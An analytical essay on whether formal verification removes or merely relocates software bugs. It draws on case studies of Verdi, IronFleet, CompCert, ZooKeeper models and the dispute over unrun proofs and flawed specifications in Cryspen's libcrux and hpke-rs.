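Verdi's shim used spaces and line breaks to separate the parts of a request, but it did not mark those that belonged to the data. Suppose the store holds value1 under key1 and value2 under key2. If a client asks for a single key whose name consists of "key1", some filler, a line break and the text of a request for key2, the server reads this as two requests and returns both value1 and value2.

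The client reads one answer per request, so it takes value1 and leaves value2 unread. When it next requests key1, it receives the leftover value2. It then gets value1 for key2 and value2 for key3. Every later answer is one place behind, because the client matches answers to requests only by their order.

The proven part of Verdi received two well-formed requests and answered both correctly. Its theorem held throughout, while the client received wrong data.

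### A specification that allowed double counting

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require servers to execute a repeated request only once, a property called exactly-once semantics. For example, if a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the reply gets lost, the client sends the request again. If the server executes both copies, the counter goes up by 2. IronFleet's code did avoid this, by recognising and discarding duplicates.

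Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code to disable duplicate removal. The modified program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with the one for IronFleet's sample counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification omitted exactly-once semantics, but did not consider the omission a bug. They said that their understanding of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, did not include exactly-once semantics. They also said that they had already known about the omission and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. In response to the report, they added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to provide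 exactly-once semantics.

Both sides agree that IronFleet's code removed duplicates, so the omission caused no wrong results in the version they tested. Whether the omission is a defect depends on what users could reasonably expect, which is part of the informal step that De Millo and colleagues described. The danger is that a programmer could later break the removal of duplicates without making the proof fail.

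Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to find such omissions by disabling random pieces of code and checking whether the proof still passes. On average, it took 18 attempts to expose the gap through one function and 8,015 through another. The other specification bug, in a sample client for Chapar, was much simpler. An assertion meant to check that a photo had arrived instead repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail.

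### A build tool that ignored a crash

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran the verifier Dafny on each source file and read its output to decide whether to continue. Dafny relied on a separate prover, Z3. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary, with an error count that left out the crash, and then a message reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it treated the file as verified and built the program.

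The downloadable version of IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of Z3 but 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. NuBuild then accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The user saw no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. The fix made NuBuild check for the crash message before the summary.

NuBuild's bug is an added defect. It can let an existing error in the program under test through by falsely reporting success, but it does not introduce a new one. The third tool bug was similar. If a user interrupted verification, Dafny reported no errors, although it did not build the program. None of these faults was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

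The harm from a false report depends on how far people rely on the word "verified". The evidence that the label reduces scrutiny is weak. Ordinary network testing might have exposed several of the shim bugs, so the developers may have trusted their proofs too much. But these were research prototypes, which often get little testing anyway. The lean-zip tester hid the proofs from the AI agent, which shows only that he thought the effect was possible. CompCert's developer responded to bug reports by extending the proofs.

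Fonseca and colleagues conclude that verification improved the reliability of the proven components. They found no protocol bugs in these components, compared with 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555 bug reports from unverified systems. They attribute this to redundancy, since a mistake in proven code survives only if the specification or the verifier also has a fault that hides it, while a single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a bug. This protection is weaker when the same misunderstanding shapes both the code and the specification, as De Millo and colleagues warned.

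The team proposes testing the assumptions around a proof. Their toolkit, which leaves the proven components alone, can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. MIT's lecture notes on the research, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, also conclude that verification improves the situation, but that engineers who verified every component would still find mismatches between components. The notes describe similar problems in FSCQ, a verified file system, where unproven code called the wrong function and the specification of one operation differed from what some users expected.

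### When the proof covers only the design

The gap is wider when engineers verify a protocol's design and programmers then write the code separately. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, studied this gap in ZooKeeper, a widely used service for coordinating groups of servers. They described its behaviour in TLA+, a modelling language, and used a model checker to explore the possible states of a small cluster. This does not prove the design correct for clusters of every size, but even a proof that did would leave the same gap between design and code.

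ZooKeeper's protocol divides time into numbered epochs, each with one leader. When a new leader takes over, the design requires every other server to record the new epoch number and accept the leader's history of updates in one indivisible step. ZooKeeper's Java code instead records the number first and then passes the updates to another thread, which saves them later.

If the server crashes in between, it restarts with the new epoch number and an old history, a state that does not exist in the design. This state can break the rule that each epoch's starting history must include the starting history of every earlier epoch, and users can lose data.

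The earlier TLA+ description of ZooKeeper treated the two actions as a single step, so a model checker could not find this bug. Ouyang and colleagues split the step to match the code and simplified other parts of the model, such as leader election, to keep the search manageable. In 17 seconds, the model checker found a sequence of 21 steps that led to a violation. In all, they found six severe bugs in ZooKeeper 3.9.1, including five that model checking could not have found with the earlier description.

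Ouyang and colleagues trace the problems to performance optimisations that ZooKeeper's developers had been making since 2017. The team modelled four proposed fixes, and the checker found a violation in each within five minutes. An older fix, already part of ZooKeeper, had introduced a new bug. The team then developed a fix that passed extensive model checking, and ZooKeeper's developers adopted it.

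Ouyang and colleagues inspected TLA+ models of five more systems, including the databases MongoDB and CosmosDB, and found that they also often omit the interaction of threads within a single server. Checking a model with this omission cannot reveal bugs in how those threads interact, but the omission does not show that the system has such bugs. To compare ZooKeeper's model with its code, the team replayed sequences of steps from the model in the running program and looked for differences. This method can expose mismatches only in the sequences that the team runs.

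## Were the remaining bugs moved, or were they there already?

Testers find nearly all the bugs in verified software outside the proven code. Those bugs may have been there from the start, in which case they make up most of what is left only because the proof removed the others. Or the verification work may have created them, and only then would it be right to say that verification moves defects.

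### Counting defects before and after a proof

A hypothetical program has 100 defects, 60 in the core that its developers plan to verify and 40 in the rest. The proof leaves 2 defects in the core, because the specification permits them, and the verification work adds 5 elsewhere, for example in build scripts. The program now has 2 + 40 + 5 = 47 defects. The total has fallen by 53%, but the share of defects outside the core has risen from 40% to 96%.

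A second invented program also has 100 defects, but only 2 are in the core. Even if the proof removes both, the same 5 added defects bring the total to 103.

| Invented program | Core | Outside | Total | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| A, after | 2 | 45 | 47 | 96% |
| B, before | 2 | 98 | 100 | 98% |
| B, after | 0 | 103 | 103 | 100% |

In the finished versions of both programs, almost every bug is outside the core, even though verification halved the defects in A and slightly increased them in B. The share of bugs outside the core therefore can't show whether verification moved them there or they were there already.

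Let C be the number of core defects before verification, R the number left in the core afterwards, and A the number that the work adds elsewhere. The defects that were outside the core all along appear in both totals and cancel, so

change in total = A − (C − R).

Verification reduces the total number of defects if A, the number of added defects, is less than C − R, and leaves the total unchanged if they are equal. The total would be unchanged with 58 added defects in program A, but with only 2 in program B.

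Developers can also literally move a defect. If a feature is hard to prove correct, they may redesign the program so that unproven code handles it. If a bug moves with the feature out of the core, C − R and A both rise by one and the total stays the same.

A count of defects gives each one the same weight, but users care about failures. The same inequality applies if each term is the number of failures those defects cause in a year. One core bug that corrupts data every week then counts for more than fifty faults in proof scripts that never affect the running program.

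### How much a proof could remove

A proof can't remove more defects than the core contains, so C limits the gain. The best available figures for distributed systems come from Fonseca and colleagues, who sampled 555 bug reports about four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). They classed 12 of the reports as protocol bugs, the kind that proofs of distributed systems mainly target. A perfect proof of every protocol would therefore have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, and 13 added defects would have more than cancelled that gain. Storage on individual servers accounted for 230 reports and management tools for another 160.

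The sample covers confirmed reports that users and developers opened between March 2015 and March 2016, without those of low severity or with no effect on correct functioning. Cassandra supplied 387 of them, but it does not explain the low share of protocol bugs. The other three systems had 4 in 168 reports, which is also about 2%. (The published categories add up to 549 rather than 555, too small a gap to matter.)

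A more serious limit is that bug reports include only the bugs people notice. A protocol bug may appear only after an unusual sequence of crashes and delays, and a user who meets one may be unable to reproduce it. Protocol bugs may therefore make up more than 2% of bugs. They may also do disproportionate harm, since a single one can make every server in a group lose the same data.

If the 11 shim bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were random draws from the same mix as the 555 reports, there would be about a 79% chance (0.978¹¹) that none of them was a protocol bug. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the proofs prevented such bugs.

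That comparison is biased against the proofs, because the three prototypes had no large storage layers or management tools. The 58 reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols are a closer match, and 12 of them (21%) are protocol bugs. If 11 bugs were drawn at random from this mix, the chance of getting no protocol bugs would be only about 8%. Bugs are not random draws, and Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare bug counts between research prototypes and products with many users. Still, the calculation modestly supports the view that the proofs removed bugs, especially because the team had searched specifically for protocol bugs.

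Compilers leave more room for improvement. Csmith exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, of which 49 (62%) and 75 (37%) were in the middle end. These shares could be too low, because Yang and colleagues could not classify 13 GCC bugs and 43 LLVM bugs that either nobody had fixed yet or a developer had fixed without recording which files changed. If all of them were middle-end bugs, the shares would be 78% and 58%.

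The shares could also be too high, because Yang and colleagues aimed Csmith at the middle end. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that builds its tests around language features prone to bugs. The fuzzer found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM in 72 hours, 79 of them in the front ends and 26 in the middle ends.

| Sample | Bugs in the protocol or middle end | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on four distributed systems | 12 of 555 | 2% |
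| GCC, tested with Csmith | 49 of 79 | 62% |
| LLVM, tested with Csmith | 75 of 202 | 37% |
| GCC, tested with FeatureFuzz | 9 of 60 | 15% |
| LLVM, tested with FeatureFuzz | 17 of 62 | 27% |

Both the compilers and the test programs differed between the two experiments. Every Csmith program is valid C, but 74 of FeatureFuzz's bugs came from programs that do not compile. A theorem like CompCert's applies only when compilation succeeds, so it would not rule out a crash on such a program in any part of the compiler.

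It is also unclear how many of these bugs matter to users. Donaldson, Cadar and colleagues (2019) report that some researchers, including reviewers of their own article, regard every miscompilation as a "ticking bomb". Others doubt that bugs found by fuzzers are worth fixing, which Donaldson, Cadar and colleagues consider reasonable for a mature compiler whose users build non-critical software. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that such bugs reach users. On at least eight occasions, application developers independently reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found.

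### Which bugs did verification add?

Estimating A requires judging whether each bug would exist if the same team had written the program without a proof. Most of the shim bugs in the three distributed systems probably would, because any server that reads requests from a network can mishandle one that arrives in two pieces.

The two specification bugs and three tool bugs are different, because without verification there would have been no specification or proof tool to contain them. Fonseca and colleagues note that none of these five made a server crash or return a wrong result.

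Two of the shim bugs are hard to classify, including Verdi's crash in a recursive function that came from proven source code. A programmer writing directly in OCaml might have used a loop, but might equally have written the same recursion.

The other is in Chapar, whose servers could send each other corrupted data because of a quirk in OCaml's standard library. If a message was too large for a network packet, sending it failed, but the library kept the beginning of the message in a buffer and could later join it to another message. The quirk can also affect OCaml programs that haven't been formally verified, but a team that did not need Coq might have chosen another language.

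By this count, nine of the 16 bugs would have existed without verification, verification added five, and two are unclear. A is therefore between 5 and 7 among the known bugs. The proofs reduced the total number of defects if they kept more than A defects out of the proven code. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody built unproven versions of the three systems.

Verification can also add defects by leading developers to use less familiar tools. IronFleet's developers wrote their proofs in Dafny, which has its own compiler to translate proven source into an ordinary programming language. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls bugs in such a compiler "particularly insidious", because neither proving nor reviewing the source can reveal them. But the essay's author, who has fuzzed Dafny, is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice.

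Coq translates CompCert's proven source into OCaml. Some researchers would prefer to generate machine code directly from the prover to avoid relying on the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this is safer, because everyday use by many people tests the OCaml compiler more thoroughly than a few verification projects could test a special-purpose code generator. They know of no bug in Coq's translation to OCaml that could have made CompCert miscompile a program.

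### CompCert's bugs outside its proofs

CompCert has a longer record than the distributed systems. Monniaux and Boulmé examined its official releases and two modified versions (forks) that other teams maintain. They found no problems in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last stage of the compiler, which has no proof.

The proven part of CompCert produces a data structure that lists the instructions for each function. Some of these are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", that no processor has. Unproven OCaml code expands each pseudo-instruction into real instructions and prints the list as assembly code. The assembler rejects malformed code, so the dangerous mistakes are valid instructions that do the wrong thing.

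One fork, for the KVX processor, contained such a mistake. The processor's "nand" instruction combines two numbers bit by bit with "and", then flips every bit of the result, but the printing code wrote "and" instead. For 12 and 10, "and" gives 8, while "nand" gives −9. The compiler chooses this instruction only for the rare C expression `~(a & b)`, and the bug stayed hidden until testers compiled randomly generated programs.

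The official version of CompCert printed some multiply-add instructions, which multiply two numbers and add a third, with their arguments in the wrong order. Swapping the last two arguments, for instance, turns 2 × 3 + 4 into 2 × 4 + 3, which gives 11 instead of 10. CompCert used these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asked for them, so few programs could have revealed the fault.

A third bug affected memory copying on ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V processors. The expanded code moves data through temporary registers, which are small storage slots in the processor. It must not overwrite a register that holds an address it still needs, so the expansion code checks whether any registers coincide. One of these checks was wrong, and CompCert could produce incorrect code with no warning from it, the assembler or the linker. CompCert also uses this operation to copy C structures,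 so the bug could occur even if the programmer never called the operation explicitly.

Any C compiler has to print instructions and copy structures, so an unproven compiler could also have bugs like these three. Monniaux and Boulmé describe the causes as common software engineering problems and recommend systematic testing of every case. They also propose moving the choice between cases into proven code, which would leave fewer choices to be made in the unproven stage.

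### Faults in the formal description

Other CompCert bugs are closer to added defects. The formal description of the assembly language lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction overwrites, so that the proven code doesn't keep needed values there. On AArch64, ARM and RISC-V, some of these lists were incomplete. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, this probably never produced wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting values in the registers missing from the lists.

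A later optimisation could have turned the omission into a serious bug. When one function calls another, the processor puts the return address in a register. A function that makes no calls does not need to save this address, so some compilers skip that step. Some of CompCert's pseudo-instructions overwrote the register without listing it. If a developer had added this optimisation for AArch64 or RISC-V, every proof would have passed, but a function using one of these pseudo-instructions could have returned to the wrong place.

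It is unclear whether verification added this defect. An unverified compiler also needs to know which registers an instruction overwrites. However, CompCert's developers had to keep the formal description and the expansion code, which were in separate files, consistent by hand, and Monniaux and Boulmé name this as one cause of the errors.

Two errors that the project fixed in 2019 are clearer cases. According to the CompCert changelog (2025), one concerned the meaning of PowerPC's register 0 in certain memory instructions, and the other concerned a flag that x86 processors set when they compare floating-point numbers. In both cases the compiler generated correct code and no failure resulted, but its developers had proved it correct "against the wrong specification". An unproven compiler couldn't have had either defect, because it has no formal model of the processor.

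The KVX fork had a similar error. The processor has a load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address, where an ordinary load would stop the program. In the formal model, this instruction returned 0 for any address outside the memory blocks the program had reserved. The real processor checks only whole pages of memory, so a load from just past the end of a block could return whatever was stored there. The proofs relied on the model, so they succeeded despite the error.

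### Features left outside the proof

CompCert's handling of bit-fields is the closest example of a redesign moving bugs out of the proven core. Bit-fields let a C programmer pack several small numbers into one machine word. For years CompCert's proofs did not cover them. An optional, unproven step rewrote each bit-field as ordinary operations on bits, and the proven compiler then translated the result. According to the changelog, CompCert generated wrong code for some data types with several bit-fields until 2018, and the rewriting step mishandled some assignments until 2021.

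A compiler built without proofs would also have to translate bit-fields and might have the same bugs. But the separate step existed because the proofs didn't cover bit-fields, so it is unclear whether to count its bugs as moved or already there.

CompCert's developers added bit-fields to the verified part of the compiler in version 3.10, released in November 2021. Monniaux and Boulmé found a gap in the new formal rules. If a program sets a few bits of a word that has no initial value and then reads those bits back, C gives them a definite value, but the rules treated the result as undefined. An optimisation could therefore be provably correct under these rules and still break such a program. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation in CompCert that did so.

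| CompCert defect | Known effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "nand" printed as "and" (KVX fork) | Wrong code | Already there |
| Multiply-add arguments in the wrong order | Wrong code | Already there |
| Wrong register check in memory copying | Wrong code | Already there |
| Bit-field rewriting errors | Wrong code | Unclear |
| Incomplete lists of overwritten registers | Probably none | Unclear |
| PowerPC and x86 modelling errors | None | Added |
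| KVX load modelled incorrectly | None reported | Added |
| Gap in the bit-field rules | None known | Added |

In this table, the defects that verification clearly added have no known effect on compiled programs. If that holds more widely, verification looks better when we count failures instead of defects. The added defects are still a risk, because each one could let a future change pass its proof yet produce wrong code.

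### Bugs reported since 2022

Users and developers have kept finding bugs in CompCert, many in the same places. In 2024 the developers fixed a bug in another pseudo-instruction, the one that reserves a stack frame, for which CompCert generated a wrong subtraction instruction on Windows. Later that year they corrected how the front end handles parameter names in functions that return a function pointer. AbsInt's notes for a commercial version, *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025), list a fix for an internal failure on ARM functions with many floating-point arguments.

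Version 3.17 followed in February 2026. According to NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17*, it corrected the front end's handling of `switch` statements, which choose between cases by comparing a value with a list of constants. C requires the compiler to convert each constant to the value's type first, so a case labelled −1 must match 4,294,967,295 if the value is an unsigned 32-bit number. The release also fixed errors in calculations that the compiler does itself, and stopped the compiler from sometimes generating memory instructions that AArch64 does not support.

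A bug fixed in 2023 is harder to classify. CompCert has a proven optimisation that reuses a function's stack frame when the function ends by calling another. In a function that takes a variable number of arguments, this could destroy the argument list while the called function still needed it. CompCert now turns the optimisation off in such functions. The fault was presumably in the formal rules for argument lists, but an unverified compiler could make the same mistake.

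The changelog lists only bugs that somebody found and fixed. Its entries are often a single line that doesn't identify the faulty component or indicate whether the bug affected any users. The changelog can show what kinds of defects remained outside the proofs, but not how many.

### A verified checker beside an unverified one

A more direct way to look for added defects is to test a verified and an unverified program that do the same job. *Keel* (2026) reports such a test of two proof checkers for BPF, a format for small programs that users can load into the Linux kernel. Each checker reads a certificate, a machine-readable proof that helps show that a BPF program is safe to run. One checker, also called Keel, is verified, and the other, from a system called BCF, is not.

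Keel's developers fuzzed both Keel and BCF's checker with about 64 million altered certificates. They compared the two checkers step by step and inspected by hand each step that BCF's checker accepted and Keel rejected. They also watched for crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour. The fuzzing exposed five numbered bugs in BCF's checker, including two that every other method the developers tried had missed. Three of the checker's bugs let a certificate make it read through a null pointer, which is a serious fault inside a kernel. A 180-byte certificate could trigger one of these three bugs.

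Keel did not crash, hang, leak memory or trigger an error detector on any certificate. The fuzzers ran compiled C code, so they tested the compiler and the step that prints Keel as C, as well as the proof. If either step had introduced a common memory fault, the experiment would probably have exposed it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Keel's developers chose the tests. They also ran both checkers as ordinary programs, outside the kernel, so the experiment did not cover the code that connects Keel to the kernel. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in that kind of code.

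## Can the proven part itself be wrong?

Nearly all the harmful bugs described so far were outside the proven code, which favours the view that verification removes defects. This evidence would be weaker if proven code also gave wrong results, or if developers described code as proven when nobody had checked the proofs. A 2026 dispute over two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, raised both possibilities.

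### Two libraries and two companies

libcrux is a Rust library that includes ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both methods are US federal standards meant to resist quantum computers. hpke-rs encrypts data for the holder of a public key. The company Cryspen developed both libraries. To verify parts of libcrux, Cryspen uses its own tool, hax, to translate the Rust code into the language of the prover F*, and then proves that the translation matches a specification.

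Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in the formal specifications and proofs.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software (2026), sells cryptographic audits, and in May it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Cryspen sells help with software verification, so its business depends on customers valuing the word "verified".

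The maker appears under two names, Cryspen and CE Labs. According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs, led by Franziskus Kiefer, on 25 June 2026. The rest of Cryspen, led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, later took the name pereq. Kobeissi's paper and several of his firm's posts now use the name CE Labs even when they describe earlier events. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) still lists one of the February posts under its original title, which named Cryspen.

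### Bytes in the wrong order

One of the nine bugs in unverified code stopped some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages. It concerned byte order. A number above 255 takes more than one byte, and the code that writes the bytes and the code that reads them have to use the same order. If the larger part comes first, 258 becomes the bytes 1 and 2, because 258 = 1 × 256 + 2. Code that reads the smaller part first interprets the same bytes as 2 × 256 + 1 = 513.

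libcrux has separate versions of its low-level code, called backends, for different kinds of processor, and they did not handle byte order consistently. The inconsistency affected an interface that Cryspen had written for Signal. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, explains that Signal's new ratchet, which keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation, needed to use ML-KEM incrementally, in a way that cryptographic libraries do not usually support.

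If two phones read different numbers from the same data, they can compute different keys, so neither can decrypt the other's messages. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarises Kobeissi's paper, reports that decryption failed on several operating systems until a fix arrived. Proofs about ML-KEM's arithmetic don't prevent this failure, because correct arithmetic on a misread number still gives a wrong key.

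The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had reported a similar bug in November 2025, in which libcrux generated different keys from the same starting data on two computers with Arm processors. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* attributes this to unverified code that stands in for a special instruction on processors that lack it. That code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted SHA-3, a hash function that both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. An advisory listed in GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms that the bug led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

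Unverified code can also mishandle a correct result from verified code. When someone has altered an encrypted message, libcrux's verified decryption routine returns an error. A wrapper in a related package, libcrux-psq, stopped the whole program when it received that error, and the correct error handling was commented out on the next line. A single such message could therefore crash a server.

Another bug was in hpke-rs, which numbers the messages it encrypts. If it uses the same number twice with one key, an attacker may be able to read or forge messages. The message counter had 32 bits, so in release builds it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The maker's advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, credits Kobeissi with first reporting the overflow.

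The ML-DSA bugs were in a more central place, the code that decides whether a signature is valid. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if the size of any of them reaches a limit. For the variant ML-DSA-65, the limit is

524,288 − 196 = 524,092.

libcrux's verifier doubled the first number by mistake and used 1,048,380 as its limit. The signature format can't hold a number larger than 524,288, so the check never rejected anything. libcrux would therefore accept some signatures that other software correctly refuses. In a second bug, the verifier failed to check one of the counts in the signature against its maximum.

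According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), the ML-DSA build file listed 27 modules as verified, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. The main signing and verification code was on a separate list of modules that F* "admits", meaning it accepts their proofs without checking them. GitLab's advisories describe both verifier bugs, and Cryspen fixed them on 4 March 2026. A customer who heard that libcrux was formally verified might reasonably have assumed that the proofs covered the decision to accept a signature.

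### A specification that turned 0 into 104

Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM contained an error in its rule for decompression. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses some of them to d bits, where d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11, and later recovers an approximate value. To decompress y, it multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division drops the fraction, so a programmer gets correct rounding by first adding half the divisor:

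decompress(y) = ⌊(3,329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3,329. Somebody had apparently copied it from there.

With d = 4, the correct formula turns 0 into ⌊8/16⌋ = 0 and 1 into 208. The specification turned 0 into 1,664/16 = 104 and 1 into 312.

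Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* says the specification disagreed with the standard on every input for all five values of d. The arithmetic supports this for four of them, but for d = 11 the two formulas differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For example, both map 0 to 0. The specification was still wrong, so this exaggeration does not affect the main finding.

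The separate file that specifies encryption also had an error. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first converting them to another form with the number-theoretic transform. It has to convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The specification omitted this last conversion in one of the two places that need it, so it added polynomials in different forms. Both errors date from August 2024, when Cryspen first added the specification. Running the specification on official test data, as Ho and colleagues do with theirs, should have exposed them.

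The Rust code was right in both cases, so neither error produced a wrong key. However, the code and this specification give different results, so no valid proof that they match can exist. F* would have had to reject any attempted proof, but the build file set it to admit, without checking, the module that connected the code to the specification. The project's status document listed that module as fully verified.

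### Proofs that nobody ran

The third error was in a proof about reading 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but the proof relied on a lemma, an intermediate theorem, stating that each one fits into a single bit and so must be 0 or 1. A developer had probably copied the lemma from the code that reads one-bit numbers and forgotten to change the 1 to 12.

Checking the proof should have exposed such an obvious falsehood, but the module was on a list of slow modules that the build accepted without checking unless someone changed a setting. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated test that changed it. The proof's instructions also contained a shortcut that accepted every goal when F* ran in its reduced "lax" mode. A comment at the top of the source file described its status as lax, but the status document gave it the highest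 rating for correctness.

*RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that openly sides with Kobeissi, reports that checked proofs covered 58.4% of the ML-KEM code in use but none of the backend for 64-bit Arm processors, which run iPhones and Android phones.

Cryspen's earlier statements about coverage differ in how much they claim:

| Date | Source | Claim about ML-KEM |
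|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Conference slides | "Full formal verification of a large code-base", with sizes for the portable and Intel versions |
| July 2025 | Package description | Portable and Intel code for arithmetic, serialization and the main algorithms is verified |
| October 2025 | Post about Signal | The Rust implementation is verified, with no limit to particular processors |

The package description, preserved in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem*, claimed proofs for serialization and the main algorithms, but Symbolic Software found modules there that the build admitted without checking their proofs. The description did not claim proofs for the Arm backend, so their absence does not contradict it. The slogan in Cryspen's *RWC 2025 Slides* (2025) is harder to defend. So is Bhargavan's October post, because someone using Signal on an Arm phone would presumably run the backend without checked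 proofs.

The fourth error was in a specification of multiplication for ML-DSA on Intel processors. The definition takes two numbers, x and y, but computes x × x, so for 3 and 2 it gives 9. The same file contains rules about this operation, such as one for multiplying by a power of two, which F* accepts as axioms. These rules describe real multiplication, so they give 6. Anyone who combined the definition with the axioms could prove that 9 = 6, and from that contradiction could prove any statement.

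Symbolic Software's argument that F* would therefore accept incorrect code seems too strong, because the file hides the definition from F*'s automatic solver. The solver uses only the axioms, which match what the processor does. A later proof might still reveal the definition and then succeed for the wrong reason. The running code was unaffected because it uses the processor's own multiplication.

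### "No bugs have been found in the verified code"

On 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first post, Cryspen published a reply by Bhargavan, who wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and acknowledged that parts of libcrux had no proofs. Bhargavan described two of the reported bugs and took personal responsibility for the one in the SHA-3 replacement. The reply did not mention hpke-rs. The same day, Symbolic Software published the three specification and proof errors it had found in ML-KEM. It published the multiplication error a week later.

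The sentence is still in Cryspen's post. According to flyingpenguin, the company did submit its own security advisories in March for issues Kobeissi had raised, with the severity ratings he had proposed. GCVE's copy of the hpke-rs advisory confirms one of these bugs. Such advisories report faults in running code but do not retract the claim about proven code.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "verified code" means. If it means Rust code whose proofs F* had checked, none of the thirteen findings contradicts the claim, because the four errors inside the boundary were in specifications and proofs, and the Rust code was correct. If it means everything the project's documents called verified, those documents were wrong, because they counted as verified some proofs that nobody had run, one of which was false.

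Other tests also suggest the running ML-KEM code was sound. Symbolic Software (2026) later built a set of 78 ML-KEM tests, many of them modelled on real bugs. Version 0.0.8 of libcrux passed 54 and failed none. The blogger bshastry (2026) compared several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, in about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. We can't tell from these results whether proofs kept the code correct, since careful programming and ordinary testing might have done the same.

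Cryspen also says in its reply that every proposed change to the repository "must reverify all the code" before it is merged. Symbolic Software's account of the build files contradicts this, unless "all the code" meant only the modules the build did not admit. Symbolic Software's version is easier to check because it gives file names and line numbers.

Bhargavan's own post gives a better example of wrong proven code. HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped develop, has 245,000 lines of verified F* code, which developers convert to C and assembly for Firefox and Linux. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. In both cases, it appears, F* had correctly proved that the code met a faulty specification. Two known specification errors in nine years is a low count for a library of that size, but it shows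 that a checked proof does not guarantee the intended result.

Another ML-DSA bug might also be in verified code. GitLab lists an advisory about the Intel version of the `use_hint` function, which mishandled a rare case in which the verifier should reject the signature. The advisory's summary does not mention whether the function had a proof. If F* had checked a proof of it, the bug would be stronger evidence against Cryspen's claim than any of the four specification and proof errors Kobeissi reported.

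### How Amazon handles the same problems

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Red Sky Alliance lists five types: processor instructions that behave differently from their formal models, missing checks in the code that calls proven routines, specifications that omit a practical requirement, mistakes in the connecting code, and errors in the specifications or proofs themselves.

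Amazon, by contrast, described its proofs as covering only portions of the library, ran them automatically on every change, and kept machine-readable records of what it had verified for each type of processor. With such a process, the false lemma about 12-bit numbers would have failed the day someone added it.

Amazon's ML-KEM code comes from mlkem-native, an open-source project that publishes a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs and asks readers to report any other risks. According to bshastry, the proofs for its C code cover memory safety and type safety, while those for its assembly code also establish that the results are correct. A wrong rounding constant in the C code might therefore pass every proof, though test data should catch it. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a conference talk abstract, discusses a case in which mlkem-native's chosen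 verification method missed a problem.

Kobeissi also proposes an audit that needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor finds the modules that the build accepts without checking their proofs, compares the specification's constants and steps with the published standard, confirms that each proof reaches the prover, and checks public claims against the build files. The first and third steps would have caught the unrun proofs in libcrux, and the second would have caught the wrong decompression constant.

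### Losing a program's meaning in translation

If the specification is right and F* checks every proof, the result can still be misleading, because F* checks a translation of the Rust code. Kobeissi (2026) examined the translator, hax, in *Verification Facade*. Hax transforms a program in 35 phases, none of them verified, and relies on F* libraries that declare 113 operations by axiom.

Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs that compile and pass functional tests. The tool hax translates each one into F* without a warning, but the translation misrepresents or leaves out something important for security. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains all five.

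One function prepares a secret key for the signature method Ed25519, which requires a certain bit of the key to be 0. The function sets the bit to 1, and then an instruction tells F* to assume that it is 0. The instruction has no effect in Rust. In F*, the bit is both 1 and 0, so every later statement about the function counts as proved. A test that signs a message and checks the signature also passes, because the faulty key still produces valid signatures.

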